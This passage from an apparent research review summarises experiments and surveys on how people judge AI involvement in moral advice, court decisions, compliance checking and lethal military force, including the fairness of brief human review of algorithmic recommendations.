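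This resembles the German preference for highlights over diagnoses, but the levels of automation aren't equivalent across stages. At the implementation stage, even "low" automation means that a program writes the entire decision, including the reasons, and a judge approves or changes it. About 81% of respondents chose this level or a higher one, including about 17% who chose the next level up, where the judge has only a limited time to reject the program's text. So the survey supports a preference for using algorithms to gather information, but it doesn't show that people want to keep them out of the verdict. Almost nobody wanted to remove the judge, with no more than 2.2% choosing full automation at any stage.

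The 53 lawyers in the sample were more sceptical than other respondents about automated implementation in particular. They may know from experience what a judge adds when writing a decision, though Barysė and Sarel point out that lawyers may also be protecting their income. The sample wasn't representative, and the survey was not an experiment. All respondents answered for all four stages in turn, which may have encouraged them to distinguish between the stages. They also judged which arrangement would produce the fairest verdict, and someone could expect a program to produce fair verdicts and still find it unacceptable.

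### When the advice is a moral judgement

Reading an eye scan and searching for relevant case law are factual tasks, but HealthComp's advice about Jason also depends on a value judgment. HealthComp may estimate the 5% risk of death from statistics, but the recommendation to operate is justified only if the chance of recovery is worth that risk. Most people who voted in Bigman and Gray's study were happy for a doctor to receive such a recommendation, perhaps because they saw it as medical expertise. When the advice is openly moral, people trust a machine less than a human.

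Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, studied AI systems designed to help people make ethical decisions. Two of their four studies, with 2,038 British participants, compared AI advisers with human ones. Each participant read two dilemmas, each with a recommendation from an adviser. Some participants saw only human advisers and the others saw only AI advisers, but the advisers' arguments were the same.

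In one dilemma, people are hiding from enemy soldiers in a cellar when a baby starts to cry, and somebody must decide whether to smother it so that the soldiers don't find and kill everyone. One adviser might recommend smothering the baby because this has better consequences overall. This advice is utilitarian, meaning that it is based only on how much good an action does in total. Another adviser might oppose smothering the baby on the grounds that killing is wrong even when it has good consequences.

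In both experiments, participants trusted the AI advisers less than human advisers who gave the same advice, and were less willing to rely on them for other issues. They would also blame a person more for following the AI's advice. They reacted this way even though the person in the dilemma could ignore the advice, just as Dr. Jones can ignore HealthComp. An advisory role therefore does not remove the objection when the advice is itself the moral judgement.

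Disagreement with the advice doesn't explain the lower trust in AI either. Participants gave their own opinion before seeing the recommendation, and they trusted the AI less even after Myers and Everett adjusted for agreement with the advice. Among participants who agreed with their adviser, those with an AI adviser expected to agree with it less often in future than those with a human one, as if the machine had got the right answer by luck. This is a problem for developers who hope to win people over by building machines that share their views.

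Utilitarian advice reduced trust in both AI and human advisers. The reduction was clearest when the advice was to deliberately harm somebody in order to save others, as in the baby dilemma. In the second experiment, such advice damaged trust in human advisers more than in AI ones, once Myers and Everett adjusted for how much participants agreed with it. The experiment also included milder dilemmas, such as whether to give money to a malaria charity that would save many children or to help buy a guide dog for a child at your son's school. In these dilemmas, participants' agreement with the advice accounted for the lower trust in utilitarian advisers.

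People do seem to expect machines in particular to be utilitarian. In the second experiment, participants were more surprised when an AI gave non-utilitarian advice. In a later study, 377 people read about four unlabelled advisers who each judged three versions of a case in which a man must kill one colleague to stop a bomb from killing others. Almost half (48.5%) thought the adviser who always recommended killing was the most likely to be an AI. People most often guessed that the adviser who always refused was the human, and they trusted that adviser most.

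Bigman and Gray argue that people object to machines making decisions because machines seem to lack a mind. People may also expect a machine to have the wrong values, and in particular to be willing to sacrifice individuals for the greater number. Keeping a doctor in charge gives some protection against this, because she can refuse the machine's advice, but it gives people no reason to think the advice is good.

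The experiments can't be used to calculate how much an advisory role narrows the gap between reactions to human and AI decision-makers, because participants didn't rate an AI that decided the same dilemmas by itself or a person who decided without advice. Participants tended to rate the AI advisers above the midpoint for trustworthiness, but lower than the human advisers.

### Checking rules that humans have set

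A machine can also play a role in moral matters without judging what is right. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues tested this role in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (March 2026). By moral compliance they mean upholding rules that someone else has made. For example, a clothing company might commit to international standards against forced labour and then use an AI to check its suppliers.

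In four of the five studies, people read about a company whose compliance checker was either an AI or one of its own executives, and they responded better to the company with the AI. In the first, 259 people rated their intention to buy the company's athletic shoes at 4.88 out of 7 with an AI checker and 4.53 with a human one. The difference was larger for a bank. People rated how appropriate the checker's actions were and how willing they were to bank there, and the combined rating was 5.24 for the AI and 4.21 for the human.

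Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to suspicion of human motives. In the bank study, participants rated the human checker's ulterior motives at 4.36 and the AI's at 3.02, and this difference statistically accounted for part of the AI's advantage. In a more direct test, the researchers told some participants that the checker, whether human or AI, had previously put financial gain ahead of ethics. They predicted that this would eliminate the AI's lead, but intention to buy fell by about 1.35 points for both, and the AI stayed about 0.3 points ahead. Participants still suspected the human more, so the test doesn't show whether suspicion of motives explains the whole advantage.

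The scenarios also made it easy to suspect the human. The person checking for forced labour was an executive whose pay depended on the company's profit, which strict checks would reduce.

The fifth study removed the executive and compared enforcing standards with setting them. Its 302 participants read about a clothing company that needed somebody either to enforce its existing labour standards or to decide what its standards should be. They then used a slider from 0 (complete preference for the human) to 100 (complete preference for the AI) to indicate whether a human called Everett or an AI called Evalu8 would produce more ethical results in that role. The average was 46.89 for enforcing the standards and 34.47 for setting them.

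People found AI more suitable as a checker than as a decider, but they did not prefer it to a human checker. Given how widely the answers varied, the score of 46.89 for checking is not statistically different from an even split at 50, while the 34.47 for deciding shows a clear preference for the human. The AI's lead in the earlier studies may therefore depend on the human checker having an obvious conflict of interest. It may also depend on participants in those studies seeing only one checker, whereas those in the fifth study compared the two side by side.

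People's explanations for their answers also changed with the role. When the job was to enforce standards, 35% mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives and 33% said that moral matters need a human. When the job was to set standards, 18% mentioned the lack of ulterior motives and 52% said that moral matters need a human.

A machine that checks decisions can have more power than one that gives advice. In the study with milk and T-shirts, participants read that the company halts its operations when a decision is flagged over a compliance problem. A doctor can ignore HealthComp's recommendation, but a factory manager in that company can't ignore a flag. Even so, participants were more willing to buy from the company when an AI did the checking. These experiments are only loosely comparable, because intending to buy milk is different from judging who may decide whether a child lives. But people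 seem to care less about how much a machine can affect the outcome than about whether it determines what is right.

Enforcing a rule can easily turn into making a moral judgement, and Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge that compliance can require discretion when rules are ambiguous or conflict. Suppose Jason's hospital allows surgery without parental consent only if waiting would cause serious harm. HealthComp could easily confirm from the phone records that staff had tried to reach his parents. But if it also determined that lifelong paralysis is serious enough to justify a 5% risk of death, it would be making the moral decision itself, even if the hospital called this compliance.

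## How closely a judge reviews the machine's recommendation

Like the doctors in the two hypothetical hospitals, a judge who receives a computer's recommendation on bail can study the case herself or glance at the recommendation and sign. So far, people seem to object much less to a hasty review than to a machine deciding alone. If they objected to both equally, courts would have a good reason to avoid hasty reviews.

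### The fairness gap between human and machine judges

Researchers who study attitudes to courts mostly ask about procedural fairness, which concerns how somebody reaches a decision, not whether the decision is right. It matters to governments partly because people are more willing to obey the law when they consider its procedures fair. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) ran two experiments, with 1,710 and 5,086 participants, to test whether Americans think a machine judge is less fair than a human one.

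In the first, each participant read one of three stories about John Smith. In one, John wants a refund for a $2,500 camera that he says arrived with a smudge on the lens. In another, police have found four pounds of marijuana in his car, and he asks for bail. In the third, he has robbed a bank, a frightened teller has died of a heart attack, and he faces 5 to 15 years in prison for manslaughter. In every story, either a human or an algorithm, each described as highly competent, decides against John.

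Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, and the algorithm scored 0.466 points lower than the human on average. The gap was 0.35 points in the refund story, 0.41 in the bail story and 0.56 in the sentencing story. The differences between the stories could easily be due to chance, so they don't establish that people mind a machine more when the stakes are higher. The second experiment used only the bail story, and the gap was 0.578.

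That is about a tenth of the scale, whereas the gap in Bigman and Gray's parole study was about 40%. One reason may be that the stories about John present the algorithm as accurate. The question is also different, since someone can consider a machine's procedure fairly reasonable and still think a machine shouldn't make the decision.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia also varied two features of the procedure. In some versions, John gets a hearing. If the judge is an algorithm, John speaks to a computer that transcribes his words, and the algorithm assesses his credibility and emotions. In some versions, the decision is interpretable, meaning John could work out how much each factor counted. The table shows the average ratings in the second experiment, calculated from the paper's regression estimates. The gaps were calculated before rounding.

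| Bail procedure | Human judge | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 | 0.52 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 | 0.65 |
| Reasoning hard to follow | 4.60 | 4.06 | 0.54 |
| Reasoning easy to follow | 4.94 | 4.32 | 0.62 |

A hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.287 points on average, and an interpretable decision raised them by 0.295. Together these roughly equal the 0.578-point gap between human judges and algorithms, and participants considered an algorithm that offered both about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia call this "algorithmic offsetting".

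But the table also shows that a hearing and a clear explanation helped the human judge at least as much as they helped the algorithm. If John gets both whether a human or an algorithm decides, the gap does not shrink. Offsetting therefore works only where human judges currently decide without a hearing or without clear reasons. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia reply that many human proceedings are like this, and that hearings before a machine might be cheap enough to offer to everyone.

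They also asked participants what they thought of the decision-maker. In a statistical analysis, beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap, beliefs about whether the decision-maker had considered all the relevant facts for 27%, and the sense that John had been able to put his case for only 2%. The analysis depends on strong assumptions that the experiment can't check. But if people prefer human judges partly because they expect them to consider all the facts, a judge in a hybrid decision who barely looks at the file should lose some of that advantage.

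### Officials who analyse only some cases

In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) varied how much work the human does. They recruited 1,598 Americans through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and asked them about three public decisions: whether the police should search everyone in a small area for weapons, whether a school should admit an applicant, and where an immigration authority should settle a refugee. Each decision depends on a prediction, such as the applicant's chance of graduating.

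Every participant read about one of four procedures and saw it in all three settings:

- With a human alone, the official analyses the case in depth and decides.
- With high involvement, an algorithm analyses the case, but the official always carries out an in-depth analysis too before deciding.
- With low involvement, the official usually relies on the algorithm alone and analyses only some cases, although she remains free to decide as she likes.
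- With a machine alone, the algorithm decides, and the official can't override it.

Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, without learning the outcome of any case.

| Procedure | Policing | School admissions | Refugee placement | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Machine with high human involvement | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
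| Machine with low human involvement | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Machine alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

These participants noticed how much the human did. Low involvement scored 0.36 points below high involvement, more than the 0.25 points between a human alone and a machine alone. The difference was statistically significant in each of the three settings.

Yet low involvement did about as well as having no machine at all, and the overall difference between 4.84 and 4.89 could easily be chance. Low involvement closed 80% of the gap and high involvement closed 224%, so people preferred a highly involved official with a machine to an official without one. But because the gap is so small, an error of 0.1 in a hybrid rating would change these percentages by 40 points.

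The overall figures also combine settings with different results. In school admissions, low involvement closed only 36% of the gap and scored significantly below an admissions board working alone. In policing there was no gap to close, because participants rated an officer alone and a machine alone almost the same. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suspect that police abuses, such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020, had damaged trust in officers. Putting a human in charge does little to help where people trust the human no more than the machine. But even in policing, an officer who always did her own analysis alongside the algorithm's scored about half a point higher than an officer or a machine alone.

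Participants seem to have liked high involvement largely because they expected it to produce the most accurate predictions. Expected accuracy doesn't explain why they disliked having the machine work alone, because they thought the machine would be about as accurate as a human working alone. This conflicts with the earlier bail experiment, in which doubts about accuracy were the largest single factor. The two studies described different tasks and measured accuracy on different scales, so it is hard to say which result is more general.

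The experiment has a more serious limitation as a test of review. A case with high involvement gets two full analyses, one by the algorithm and one by the official, while most cases with low involvement get only the algorithm's. Participants may have valued the second analysis rather than the official's scrutiny of the machine. The experiment also had no version in which an official worked alone and carelessly, so we can't tell whether people rate low involvement worse because it leaves more to a machine or because they dislike officials who don't read the file.

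### A brief review by a judge

The two research teams then worked together to fill the second gap. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants judged decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration.

Each participant assessed one of five versions of a court, as described in the University of Hong Kong's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2026), the announcement of a talk on this research. One version was a "robot court" without human oversight. The others were a human court without algorithms and a hybrid court in which algorithms assist a human judge, each with either a thorough or a brief review by the judge. People might dislike a hasty judge whether or not she uses an algorithm, so varying the review in both courts lets the researchers separate a penalty for haste from a penalty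 for relying on a machine.

As in the earlier experiments, participants considered the robot court less fair than the human court. The hybrid court closed around 100% of this gap, even when the judge gave the recommendation only minimal scrutiny. The experiment had thousands of participants, so it was unlikely to miss a large remaining difference.

This result is surprising given the 2022 analysis. If more than a quarter of the preference for human judges comes from a belief that they consider all the facts, a brief review should have closed only part of the gap. Perhaps people think the judge doesn't need to go through the facts because the algorithm already has. Or perhaps they care more about whether the judge can reject the recommendation than about how long she spends reviewing it.

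The second explanation fits Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's results fairly well. Their low-involvement official kept the power to decide differently, while the description of the machine deciding alone stated that nobody could override it. But neither experiment tests the effect of this power separately. Such a test would need a judge who studies every file closely but has no authority to overrule the algorithm. If people objected to that court as much as to a robot court, it would mean they value the judge's authority rather than the close review.

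Reactions also differed by race and politics. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues found that the hybrid closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Earlier, in September 2025, the project had one experiment with about 4,800 observations. A seminar notice from the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE, 2025) reported then that the gap between human and robot courts was smaller among Black participants than among White ones. By March 2026, the project had more than 7,400 observations, and the University of Hong Kong announcement reported that Black participants considered the hybrid courts less fair than White participants did.

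Distrust of human judges could explain why the gap is smaller among Black participants, because someone who expects unfair treatment from a judge has less to lose from a machine. It doesn't explain why Black liberals were still bothered by adding the algorithm and rated the hybrid below the human court.

They may fear that software trained on past decisions will repeat past discrimination and that a judge won't correct it. They may even expect the judge and the software together to do worse than either alone. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite experiments by Green and Chen (2019) in which people who used risk predictions were more likely to depart from them to the disadvantage of Black defendants. These explanations are guesses, however, and the pattern may not extend to other public decisions. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's own sample, Black participants gave higher fairness ratings on average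 than other participants and expected greater accuracy even from the machine alone.

### Human-washing

Human-washing means using token human review to make a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn that this is more likely because people are insensitive to how thorough the review is.

In a hypothetical example, a court decides 1,000 bail applications a year using an algorithm that wrongly recommends jail in 50 of them. A judge who spends an hour on each case catches 40 of these errors, while one who spends three minutes catches 5. The longer review keeps 35 more people out of jail but takes 1,000 hours instead of 50. If the public considers both procedures equally fair, the court gets no extra approval for the additional 950 hours and few complaints if it skips them. A court under pressure to save money will then be tempted to choose the three-minute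 review.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach had drawn a more hopeful conclusion from a similar result. Since low involvement scored about as well as a human alone, they suggested that moving towards algorithms might disturb the public less than the legal debate implies. Both conclusions can be right. Whether easy public acceptance is good news depends on how good the algorithm is, and we can learn almost nothing about that from fairness ratings.

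The experiments measured only approval, so the warning is about a risk rather than what courts already do. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, found that AI aids have had little or no effect on bail and sentencing decisions, which suggests that judges are not following them blindly. Participants also were not told that the algorithm was flawed. They might react very differently to a brief review after reading that it had missed an obvious mistake.

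The experiments may, however, understate the problem, because the descriptions stated how closely the judge had looked, whereas a real defendant usually doesn't know whether the judge spent three minutes or an hour on his file. Telling him might not help much if people consider a review they know was brief just as fair as a longer one.

### Other tests of adding a human

A smaller experiment also found that people rate a hybrid judge about as fair as a human one. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, told 264 participants that a legal decision came from a human, an AI, or both together. Participants rated the AI alone as significantly less fair, both in its procedure and in how it treated the people involved.

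This adds only a little to the evidence. If the three groups were equal in size, each had 88 people, and the margin of error on a difference between two groups was about 0.3 standard deviations. The entire gap in the 2022 bail experiment was only slightly larger, so Demir and colleagues could have missed a substantial difference between the hybrid and the human judge.

An older experiment on bail, by Simmons (2018), had 600 participants. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach report that it found no difference in perceived fairness between judges who used a computer program and judges who didn't. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia cite the same work as evidence that people are sceptical of judges who use predictive algorithms. Because these readings differ so much, the experiment is weak support for either side.

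Outside the courts, the benefit of adding a human is less certain. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied how a city might detect illegal holiday rentals, using a system proposed in Amsterdam as their model. They first interviewed 21 holiday-rental hosts, to whom three features seemed to matter: whether a human takes part in the decision, whether the software follows fixed rules or estimates probabilities, and whether its data are public.

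Yurrita and colleagues then varied all three features in an experiment with 223 people. Only the human's participation clearly affected what people thought of the decision-maker. They considered a human working with software more able and more benevolent than software alone. They may also have thought it had more integrity, though this result is exploratory. Participants who saw more ability and integrity in the decision-maker also considered the procedure fairer, which seems to be how adding a human improved perceived fairness.

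If so, people infer competence and honesty from a human's involvement, and human-washing would exploit this inference. But the experiment had no version with a human deciding alone, so it can't show how much of the fairness gap the human closed.

Yurrita and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that found no significant difference in perceived fairness between full automation and a hybrid. A human supervised every decision in the first experiment, and only the decisions in which the algorithm had low confidence in the second. The first result is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that any human review will satisfy people, since supervising every decision sounds more thorough than the brief review that was enough in court.

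Yurrita and colleagues distinguish between a human who supervises an algorithm and one who takes its advice. A supervisor watches the machine's process, while a judge who consults a recommendation still makes her own decision. That may be why the judge gets more credit, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Why depth of review mattered in one experiment and not in another

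Participants in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment cared about how much the human did, while participants in the experiment by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues hardly cared. The most obvious difference is that the first experiment was about police, schools and immigration offices, and the second was about courts and arbitration. People may believe that a judge's training and independence make even a quick review somewhat useful, but may not believe the same about a school board.

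The setting may not be the main explanation. High involvement scored higher than low involvement by 0.28 points in policing, 0.43 in school admissions and 0.35 in refugee placement, so the effect appeared in three quite different settings. Policing and bail decisions also both depend on predicting the risk of future crime. Still, no single experiment seems to have varied the depth of review in both a court and a school, so the setting could still be a cause.

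The wording probably explains more. In a brief review, the judge still looks at the recommendation in John's case, however quickly. With low involvement, the official doesn't analyse the file at all in most cases, so an applicant to the school might reasonably see this as a lottery over whether any human considers her application. High involvement adds a complete second analysis, which is more than a careful reading of the algorithm's answer. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach were thus comparing two procedures that differ much more than a long and a short review do, so it isn't surprising that participants reacted more strongly.

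The two experiments also agree more than they first appear to. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues emphasise whether a hybrid court matches a human court, and low human involvement nearly met that standard too, except in school admissions. In both experiments, then, a little human involvement was usually enough to match a human working alone. They differ on whether more involvement brings any further benefit.

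The court experiments could have missed an effect of review depth because participants often forget details of a procedure. In the 2022 experiments, about a fifth of participants answered incorrectly when asked whether John had received a hearing. But the hearing still raised ratings by about 0.3 points. If a thorough review mattered to people as much as a hearing does, an experiment with thousands of participants would probably have detected it. Patients in Schaffernak and colleagues' research also reacted to a comparable detail, whether the doctor had made a judgment before seeing the AI's diagnosis.

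Each participant in the two experiments read about only one level of review, so the chance to compare procedures can't explain why the experiments differ. But the lack of a comparison could explain why people tolerate shallow review. Someone who reads only that a judge reviewed the recommendation briefly has no thorough review to compare it with, and may assume that brief reviews are normal in a busy court.

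People's preferences can change when they compare procedures side by side. According to Yurrita and colleagues, Nagtegaal (2021) found that people preferred a hybrid to a human for complex tasks when they saw both options, but not when each person saw only one. Comparison might also change preferences between thorough and brief review, which would be easy to test by showing both courts to the same participants.

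The answer would affect who is likely to demand careful review. A defendant usually sees one court and one judge, much like the participants in these experiments. If people object to shallow review only when they see the alternative, most of the pressure for better review will have to come from lawyers, journalists and legislators, who can compare courts.

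## Human approval of lethal force

Armies, like hospitals and courts, have to decide how much to leave to machines, but military decisions are often meant to kill. In surveys, people accept most military uses of AI and object most strongly to machines that kill without human involvement. It is less clear whether a human's approval would satisfy them, because few studies describe an attack that a machine proposes and a human approves.

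### Finding targets, proposing attacks and attacking unaided

Software could contribute in three ways to a strike like the one in Bigman and Gray's story, in which a drone spots a suspected terrorist:

- It could find targets. The software searches the drone's video and flags the man, and officers then check who he is and decide whether, when and how to attack.
- It could propose attacks for approval. The software recommends firing a missile at the man now, and nothing happens until the colonel agrees.
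- It could attack unaided. The software identifies the man and fires without asking anybody.

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, define an autonomous weapon, which opponents call a "killer robot", as a weapon that, once launched, selects and engages targets without further human input. A remote-controlled drone that lands by itself doesn't qualify, because a human still picks the target. The Israeli Harpy may qualify, because it searches for enemy radar and dives into it, and the people who launched it can't stop it once it has found a target. Humans still decide whether to launch an autonomous weapon, even though they don't choose its target.

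Software that only finds targets can greatly influence who dies, since officers are unlikely to consider a man it never flags. But people's objections seem to depend mostly on whether the machine fires by itself.

### Six uses in nine countries

The best recent evidence comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). For this study, the polling company Ipsos asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries in early 2026 how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three of the uses are lethal and three are not. Each set of three is meant to run from decision support, through a human in the loop, to full autonomy. The last column of the table is a simple average of the nine countries' means.

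| What the AI does | Intended category | UK | US | China | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses satellite images to find enemy supply routes | Non-lethal, decision support | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.50 | 5.27 |
| Recommends safe evacuation routes from combat information | Non-lethal, human in the loop | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.47 | 5.15 |
| Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Non-lethal, autonomous | 4.71 | 4.99 | 5.52 | 5.10 |
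| Identifies potential targets for future air strikes | Lethal, decision support | 4.67 | 4.85 | 5.41 | 5.05 |
| Suggests attack options during combat | Lethal, human in the loop | 4.45 | 4.83 | 5.40 | 4.92 |
| Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention | Lethal, autonomous | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.98 | 4.51 |

On average, support falls as the machine gains control, and it falls much further for lethal uses. Between decision support and autonomy, support drops by 0.17 points for non-lethal uses and 0.54 for lethal ones. Most of the drop for lethal uses comes when the machine goes from suggesting attacks to attacking unaided, which lowers support by 0.42 points. Going from finding targets to suggesting attacks lowers it by 0.13.

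The autonomous weapon got the lowest rating in every country. Its average rating was 4.15 in Germany, 4.22 in Finland, 4.42 in France, 4.65 in Italy, 4.87 in Spain and 5.06 in Taiwan. The midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale is 4, not 3.5 as the paper states. Only the British average is below 4, and with a margin of error of about 0.14 it could easily be 4. So even the least popular use got a neutral or mildly favourable rating on average.

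These averages may overstate support a little. About one person in eight rated none of the six uses, mostly by choosing "cannot assess". In France, almost a third gave no rating for the autonomous weapon. The people who rated nothing tended to object more strongly to autonomous weapons on principle and to see fewer benefits in AI.

Earlier polls found much more hostility. In December 2020, 62% of respondents in 28 countries opposed autonomous weapons and 21% supported them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021). Human Rights Watch co-founded the campaign that commissioned the poll. In 2018, 58% of Italian and 60% of Chinese respondents were opposed, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The polls can't establish a trend because the 2018 question described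 the weapons differently, contrasting them with drones whose targets humans select. Attitudes may also have softened since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### What else changes between the six uses

The drop of 0.42 points may reflect objections to the task as well as to the missing human, because suggesting attack options and destroying enemy units are different tasks. The survey therefore doesn't measure how much people value human approval. A cleaner comparison would describe one strike on one target and change only whether the software flags the target, proposes the attack or fires.

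None of the six items mentions approval either. Jungherr and colleagues place "suggests attack options" under human in the loop, but the item describes only AI making suggestions. A respondent might imagine AI in an advisory role, with officers weighing its plans alongside several of their own, or a colonel who routinely approves a suggestion every thirty seconds.

The wording also makes it unclear whether lethality causes the sharper fall. In the lethal autonomous item, the system acts "without human intervention". In the non-lethal item, AI controls the jamming drones, but the wording does not rule out human supervision. If respondents pictured an operator watching the drones, they would have had little reason to rate them lower. In Italy, Spain, Taiwan and China, the drones even scored slightly higher than the evacuation advice.

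The scenario probably also raised the autonomous weapon's rating, because the item describes a defence system that destroys enemy units on a battlefield with no civilians present. Many people who accept this might reject a drone that hunts for a suspect in a city. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge this and expect an offensive weapon to provoke more objections of principle.

Each participant also rated all six uses, so they could compare the autonomous weapon with milder uses. That may have widened the gap between the ratings, as joint evaluation often does.

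### How much principled opposition predicts

Jungherr and colleagues measured principled opposition by asking people how far they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using them is morally unacceptable. They then estimated how well this opposition predicts support for military AI, holding other attitudes, age, gender and education constant.

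Principled opposition barely predicts the average rating of all six uses (β = -0.02). For the autonomous weapon alone, β is -0.17, meaning that somebody whose principled opposition was one standard deviation above average rated the weapon about 0.17 points lower on the seven-point scale. The corresponding figure for believing that AI benefits society is +0.74. A person's general opinion of AI therefore predicts their view of an autonomous weapon better than their moral objection to such weapons does.

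This is odd, because nearly everyone endorsed the principle that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Average agreement was above 6 out of 7 in seven of the nine countries. In Spain it was 6.09, yet Spaniards rated the appropriateness of a system that kills without human intervention at 4.87. Some may have thought of "enemy units" as vehicles, or assumed that the soldiers who switch the system on control it. Others may agree with the principle in the abstract but drop it when a specific case sounds useful.

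High agreement also makes the principle a weaker predictor, because answers vary little when nearly everyone says yes. Some respondents may also tend to choose high numbers whatever the question. This tendency could help explain the surprising result that people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of the autonomous weapon (β = 0.19), and it would hide part of the effect of principled opposition. Jungherr and colleagues suggest instead that people who consider AI dangerous may want their own army to have it before an enemy does, but the survey can't show which explanation is right.

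### Putting a price on human oversight

An experiment registered in May 2026, *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, would test the value of oversight more directly. Chan and Kurtis (2026) planned to randomly assign about 1,500 US adults to four groups of 375. Two groups would consider AI weapons and two would consider AI judges. In each pair, one group would consider a fully autonomous AI, and the other would consider an AI with a human who authorises or can override each decision.

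Each participant compares the AI system with the present one, in which humans decide:

1. The participant first chooses between the two systems without being told of any difference in results.
2. The AI system then gets better in steps of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, until the participant accepts it. Anyone who still refuses at 30% faces further offers of up to 100%.
3. The participant repeats this for three kinds of improvement. For weapons these are military success, protection of civilians and cost.
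4. Further questions ask how much worse the AI could be in one respect if it were better in another.

A person's switching point is the smallest improvement they accept, and a "never-switcher" refuses every offer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the typical participant wants civilians to be 20% safer before accepting an autonomous weapon, but only 5% safer before accepting one with human oversight. Oversight would then matter as much to that person as making civilians another 15 percentage points safer.

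Participants can also adjust a $100 donation to an organisation that campaigns against the AI in question (Stop Killer Robots for the weapons groups). They earn a $0.75 bonus for leaving the donation unchanged and nothing for cancelling or doubling it. The task is meant to make expressing a strong opinion costly, but only one participant's choice takes effect, so the average cost is almost nothing.

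The registration gives 15 to 29 May 2026 as the dates of the experiment, but Chan and Kurtis do not appear to have published any results. Several outcomes are possible, and they would have quite different implications:

| If human oversight... | It would suggest that... |
|---|---|
| lowers switching points about equally for weapons and judges | people object to machines deciding, whatever the decision, and a human's involvement eases that objection |
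| lowers them much more for weapons | human control matters especially when the decision is to kill |
| lowers them but leaves as many never-switchers | a human reassures people who worry about results, but not those who reject the machine on principle |
| makes little difference | people object to any AI involvement, or doubt that the human will stop the machine |

Comparing responses across the three kinds of improvement would also help show what participants object to. A participant who accepts an AI weapon if it spares more civilians, but not if it only saves money, however much, objects to trading human judgement for money rather than to machines as such.

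The design has two weaknesses for this purpose. First, with 375 people per group, the margin of error could be about 7 percentage points for a difference between two groups, and about 10 points when comparing oversight's effect on weapons with its effect on judges, so only a large difference between those effects would show up clearly. Second, "authorises or can override" combines approval with veto. If the colonel does nothing, the weapon holds fire when approval is required but fires when the colonel only has a veto. An army therefore couldn't tell from the results which kind of "human oversight" the public accepts.

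### Fixed principle or fear of mistakes

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons cite the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that appeals to the "dictates of the public conscience". It therefore matters to them whether the public objects on principle, since an objection that disappears once the weapons improve would be a weak basis for a permanent ban.

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested this with 999 US adults in June 2022. Participants read about a UN-mandated operation against the armed group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village and can use either a drone whose human pilot picks the target or a drone whose program picks it. Civilians might die if the drone mistakes them for insurgents.

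Only 7% of people preferred the autonomous drone when they were given no figures for the risk of hitting civilians. The odds of choosing it doubled when people read that both drones were equally likely to hit civilians, and rose another tenfold when they read that the piloted drone was somewhat more likely to. These ratios imply that support went from 7% to about 13% and then to about 60%.

Much of the initial aversion therefore seems to come from an assumption that the autonomous drone makes more mistakes. In a separate survey, 300 Americans read the version without figures and estimated the risk of misidentification at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. People who thought the risks were equal still tended to prefer the pilot, so expected mistakes don't explain all of the aversion. But participants had to pick one drone, and when the risks are the same, even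 a slight preference for a human would decide the choice.

The people who didn't switch are better evidence of a fixed principle. Around 40% still chose the human pilot after reading that he was more likely to kill civilians by mistake. Support for the machine didn't increase significantly further when its advantage was much bigger. These participants may have disbelieved the figures, but many of them probably object to a program choosing whom to kill, even when it is more accurate.

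Two other possible explanations, accountability and the victim's dignity, had less support. Telling participants that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths made no significant difference to their choice. In a further survey of 1,037 people, 41% considered it less ethical for a computer program to kill somebody than for a human pilot to do so. But 71% saw no difference for the victim's dignity, although campaigners often argue that there is one.

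The American results seem to hold elsewhere. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that information about the risk of error had similar effects in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, which counters the suspicion that people accept such weapons only against terrorists. Support was highest in China, where Jungherr and colleagues also found relatively high acceptance.

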